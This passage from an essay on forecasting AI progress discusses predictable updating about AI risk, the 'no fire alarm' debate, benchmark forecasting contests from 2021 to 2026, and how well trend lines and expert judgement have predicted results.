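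He also gives a reason to expect more cases like Deep Blue. People are unsure how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. A forecaster who ignores this will read too much into early successes.

Extending the example above shows how much a surprise in language should change the forecast for robotics. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the two fields always advance at the same pace and a 50% chance that their paces are unrelated. An early success in language raises the chance of fast progress in language to 80%. The chance for robotics then rises to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If the forecaster were sure that the two paces were unrelated, the chance for robotics would stay at 50%.

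Shared causes are much easier to see afterwards. Few people in 2016 could have known that one method would overcome both the pronoun test and the school science test three years later. A forecaster who demands proof of a shared cause before revising anything will therefore react too slowly. Forecasters should instead give a shared cause some probability, as in the robotics example, and raise it when the same method starts to work in several areas.

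### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became more worried about AI each time they tried a better model. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argued that this makes sense only if the model surprised them or they learned something else new. People who had expected it to be that good should have been worried already.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next major model will be alarmingly capable. They will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because the model doesn't exist yet, they are contradicting themselves. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of dates, such as the chance of human-level AI by 2040.

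Carlsmith explains that forecasters can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, because only the average revision has to be zero. He gives an example, suggested by Katja Grace, of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the people in the boat, so their risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and the risk will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can similarly expect to become a little more worried as it approaches.

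There is a limit to how much more worried a forecaster should expect to become. If their probability for an event is now p, the chance that it will later be at least x times as high can't exceed 1/x. Otherwise, those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future probabilities above p. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance should therefore think it at most 10% likely that they will ever raise that to 10%.

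Carlsmith used his own forecast as an example. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. He realised that if he were looking at a real system, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implies, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

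The argument works only for people who trust their future judgement. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will suddenly seem likely once they are on the plane. That person should not raise their estimate of the risk in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self because he expects to know more about AI later, but another person could reasonably expect to be carried away by an impressive demonstration.

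He also accepts that people don't have a complete set of consistent probabilities, especially for very unlikely events. A person who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake, even though such a jump was supposed to be very unlikely. Staying close to the old number for the sake of consistency would make the forecast worse.

The rule is also easy to misapply to published forecasts. The survey date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 and then to 2042. Extrapolating to 2037 now is justified only if respondents keep making the same mistake. If each move was a reasonable response to real news, the next could go either way. Among the people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the date had, if anything, moved later.

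### Waiting for a clear sign

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that people who wait for a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that everyone will recognise will not see one before AGI itself arrives. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. He thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone who hears it knows that leaving is now acceptable. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people can argue about what it means. He expects them to be able to argue about every sign of approaching AGI in the same way.

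One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that even inventors often don't see success coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is 50 years away or two. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by today's tools, even though a graduate student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

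Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun test. He wrote in 2017 that this forecast had about a year left. It seems to have held, because programs passed 90% on the original collection only in November 2019, but the same forecast over three years would probably have failed.

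These examples are selective. Wright's and Fermi's forecasts are famous because both men were about to succeed, and many other people who said "50 years" were right or too optimistic. Yudkowsky accepts this. He argues that distant forecasts contain little information, so people who think preparation will be necessary should begin without waiting for agreement. He doesn't claim that a distant forecast means AGI is near.

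In her long reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) disputes the comparison to fire alarms because people often ignore real ones. In one experiment, participants kept filling out questionnaires while an alarm rang, often assuming someone would come and lead them out. She also doubts that embarrassment is the whole reason people are less cautious in company. This weakens Yudkowsky's explanation, but it doesn't provide the sign he says is missing.

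Oren Etzioni, who in 2015 had asked for evidence that AI was close, later proposed "canaries", achievements that would warn that human-level AI was approaching. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that a canary is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommends that governments choose in advance the triggers for reconsidering their plans. Its examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Only the organisation using a trigger has to agree on it, which avoids much of the problem Yudkowsky describes. But a government that waits for AI to automate half of AI research may have very little time to act.

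The release of ChatGPT is the best test so far of Yudkowsky's claim. Afterward, researchers expected human-level AI much sooner and governments began to discuss regulation, so one public event can change many minds. But people polled in 2026 still disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive. The claim has therefore held up for nine years, though nobody can fully test it until AGI exists.

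### Forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems his group had collected from school mathematics contests. The best system at the time scored 6.9%, and someone had told the group that the collection was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

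Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compared forecasts for June 2022 with the actual results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. Progress in recognising actions in videos was slightly faster than they expected, while progress in recognising images altered to fool the software was slower. Both large surprises were in tasks for language models, which suggests a shared cause that did not extend to altered images.

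Steinhardt considered whether the entrants had been careless. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. By 2022, the score had already reached the 75th percentile of their forecast. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecast of just over 50% for 2025 was surprisingly high.

Researchers announced the 50.3% score, from a Google model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the announcement had come one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Either way, the forecasters had assigned too little probability to a sudden jump.

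Ajeya Cotra reviewed this and other evidence in 2023 for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. She concluded that machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people had underestimated language models. Researchers rarely publish forecasts, so some of her evidence is what people later said they had expected. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, said he had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Unlike the contest results, such recollections can be distorted by faulty memory and by which people's statements are selected.

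Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports how they turned out. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters had a reasonable range for MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt checked it, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

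Steinhardt also checked his reasoning, because a forecaster can make an accurate forecast by luck. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, and several had roughly the effect he expected. But he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data, and that a new record could come from a system that was worse in some respects. The 2023 winner, for example, used far less mathematical text in its final training than Minerva had.

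In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters. In their first answers, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Many had apparently not heard about Minerva, which had already passed 50%. The experts did better, possibly only because they knew about Minerva. Both groups had forecast 2024 rather than 2023, so Steinhardt could only compare their answers with Metaculus users' later forecasts for 2024. His ranking of experts above superforecasters was therefore provisional.

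### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict several measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had limited experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. About a third also gave an optional 80% range for each answer. If such ranges are accurate, about 80% of them should contain the result.

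| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
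| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On average, 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the ideal. The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks, underestimating revenue by almost half and expecting far more public concern than there was.

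They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median answers have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are a very small test.

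The FrontierMath forecasts show how people reacted to a surprise. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The forecasters were right to revise but went slightly too far. OpenAI had measured the 25% itself, and Epoch AI later got no more than 18.7% for the same model. A forecaster should check how a surprising result was measured before reacting to it.

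Some forecasters predicted scores of about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Faulty test problems may have kept the actual scores down. If so, the forecasters misjudged the benchmark more than the progress in coding.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the typical participant expected human-level AI by 2030 and was about right on the benchmarks. People who expected it later scored just as well. The benchmark results were therefore about equally likely under both views, so by Bayes' rule they should hardly change the odds between them. AI Futures Project says that, taken naively, the typical participant's accuracy suggests AI is on track for 2030, but two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much further AI will have to go after that.

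The organisation's own staff did well, and one came tenth out of 413, but in their worst errors they overestimated the pace of progress. Others confidently predicted much faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. It also lists a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

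Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also had mixed results by the middle of the year. They included solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which no model had managed in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got full marks in July. But no system had yet turned a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as one of her favourite games.

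### Expert judgement and trend lines

A forecaster can ask experts what they expect, or measure past progress and extend the trend. In several of these cases, extending the trend would have been more accurate. Many people who underestimated scores on Cybench had reasoned that the tasks were hard, without looking at how fast scores were rising. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking looks dangerous.

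The gap was largest for the cost of training. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $35 million in 2017, by one rough estimate. To go from there to $180 million in 2030, costs would have to rise by only about 13% a year, but Epoch AI finds that they have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Readers of Cotra's review pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. Even before 2030, the forecast is almost certainly far too low, given how much AI companies already spend on computing.

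Trend lines also fail. Many of the 2025 forecasters assumed that AI companies' revenue would grow two or three times a year. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling from there would have given $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Extending the faster growth that followed would be worse. Anthropic's revenue later grew at an annualised 8,400%, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a podcast episode. At that rate, it would equal the output of the world economy in 2028.

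A new benchmark may have no trend to extend. When the MATH contest opened, only a couple of models had results. The researchers who built the test noticed that scores rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. That was a sensible reading of very little data, and it gave no reason to expect a jump to 50%. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how scores had changed on other new benchmarks. On one language test, they had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. This would not have predicted the MATH result, but it was a good reason to forecast a wider range.

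Experts are most useful when they know of a cause that the trend line doesn't yet reflect. Steinhardt combined the two methods in his 2022 forecast by starting with past rates of improvement and then asking what could speed them up or slow them down. Informal expert opinion seems to be worth much less. Steinhardt thought his colleagues' casual remarks had been too pessimistic in 2021, but the formal forecasts experts made a year later impressed him. People who offer formal forecasts may already be better forecasters, but having to write down a number probably also helps.

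### Forecasts further ahead

Success at predicting next year's benchmark scores doesn't show that anyone can predict AI ten years ahead. The RAND report notes that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check how accurate its methods are. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build such a record. Since June 2025 it has been questioning a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it plans to continue until 2028.

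Most of the published forecasts from its first three rounds are for 2030 or 2040, so they are more useful for measuring disagreement than accuracy. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. Profession explains little of this disagreement. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. The public expected slower progress than the experts on 71% of questions.

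One of the panel's results also shows how easily a forecast can be misread. The institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress had come closest to reality, and the experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario while giving that scenario almost no chance of winning the most votes.

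People who made bold forecasts have begun to grade them. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* examines a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. By mid-2026, its author judged three of the main predictions to be on track, four to be open or too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fall behind, to be clearly wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reviews the 2025 forecasts from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. After accounting for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, its model puts the rapid phase between mid-2028 and mid-2030, slightly later than without the slowdown.

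Early in 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, new results were already moving their forecasts earlier again. Both changes may have been reasonable responses to the news. But if a forecaster's dates regularly move one way and then back, the reversal is predictable, and by Carlsmith's argument the first move should have been smaller.
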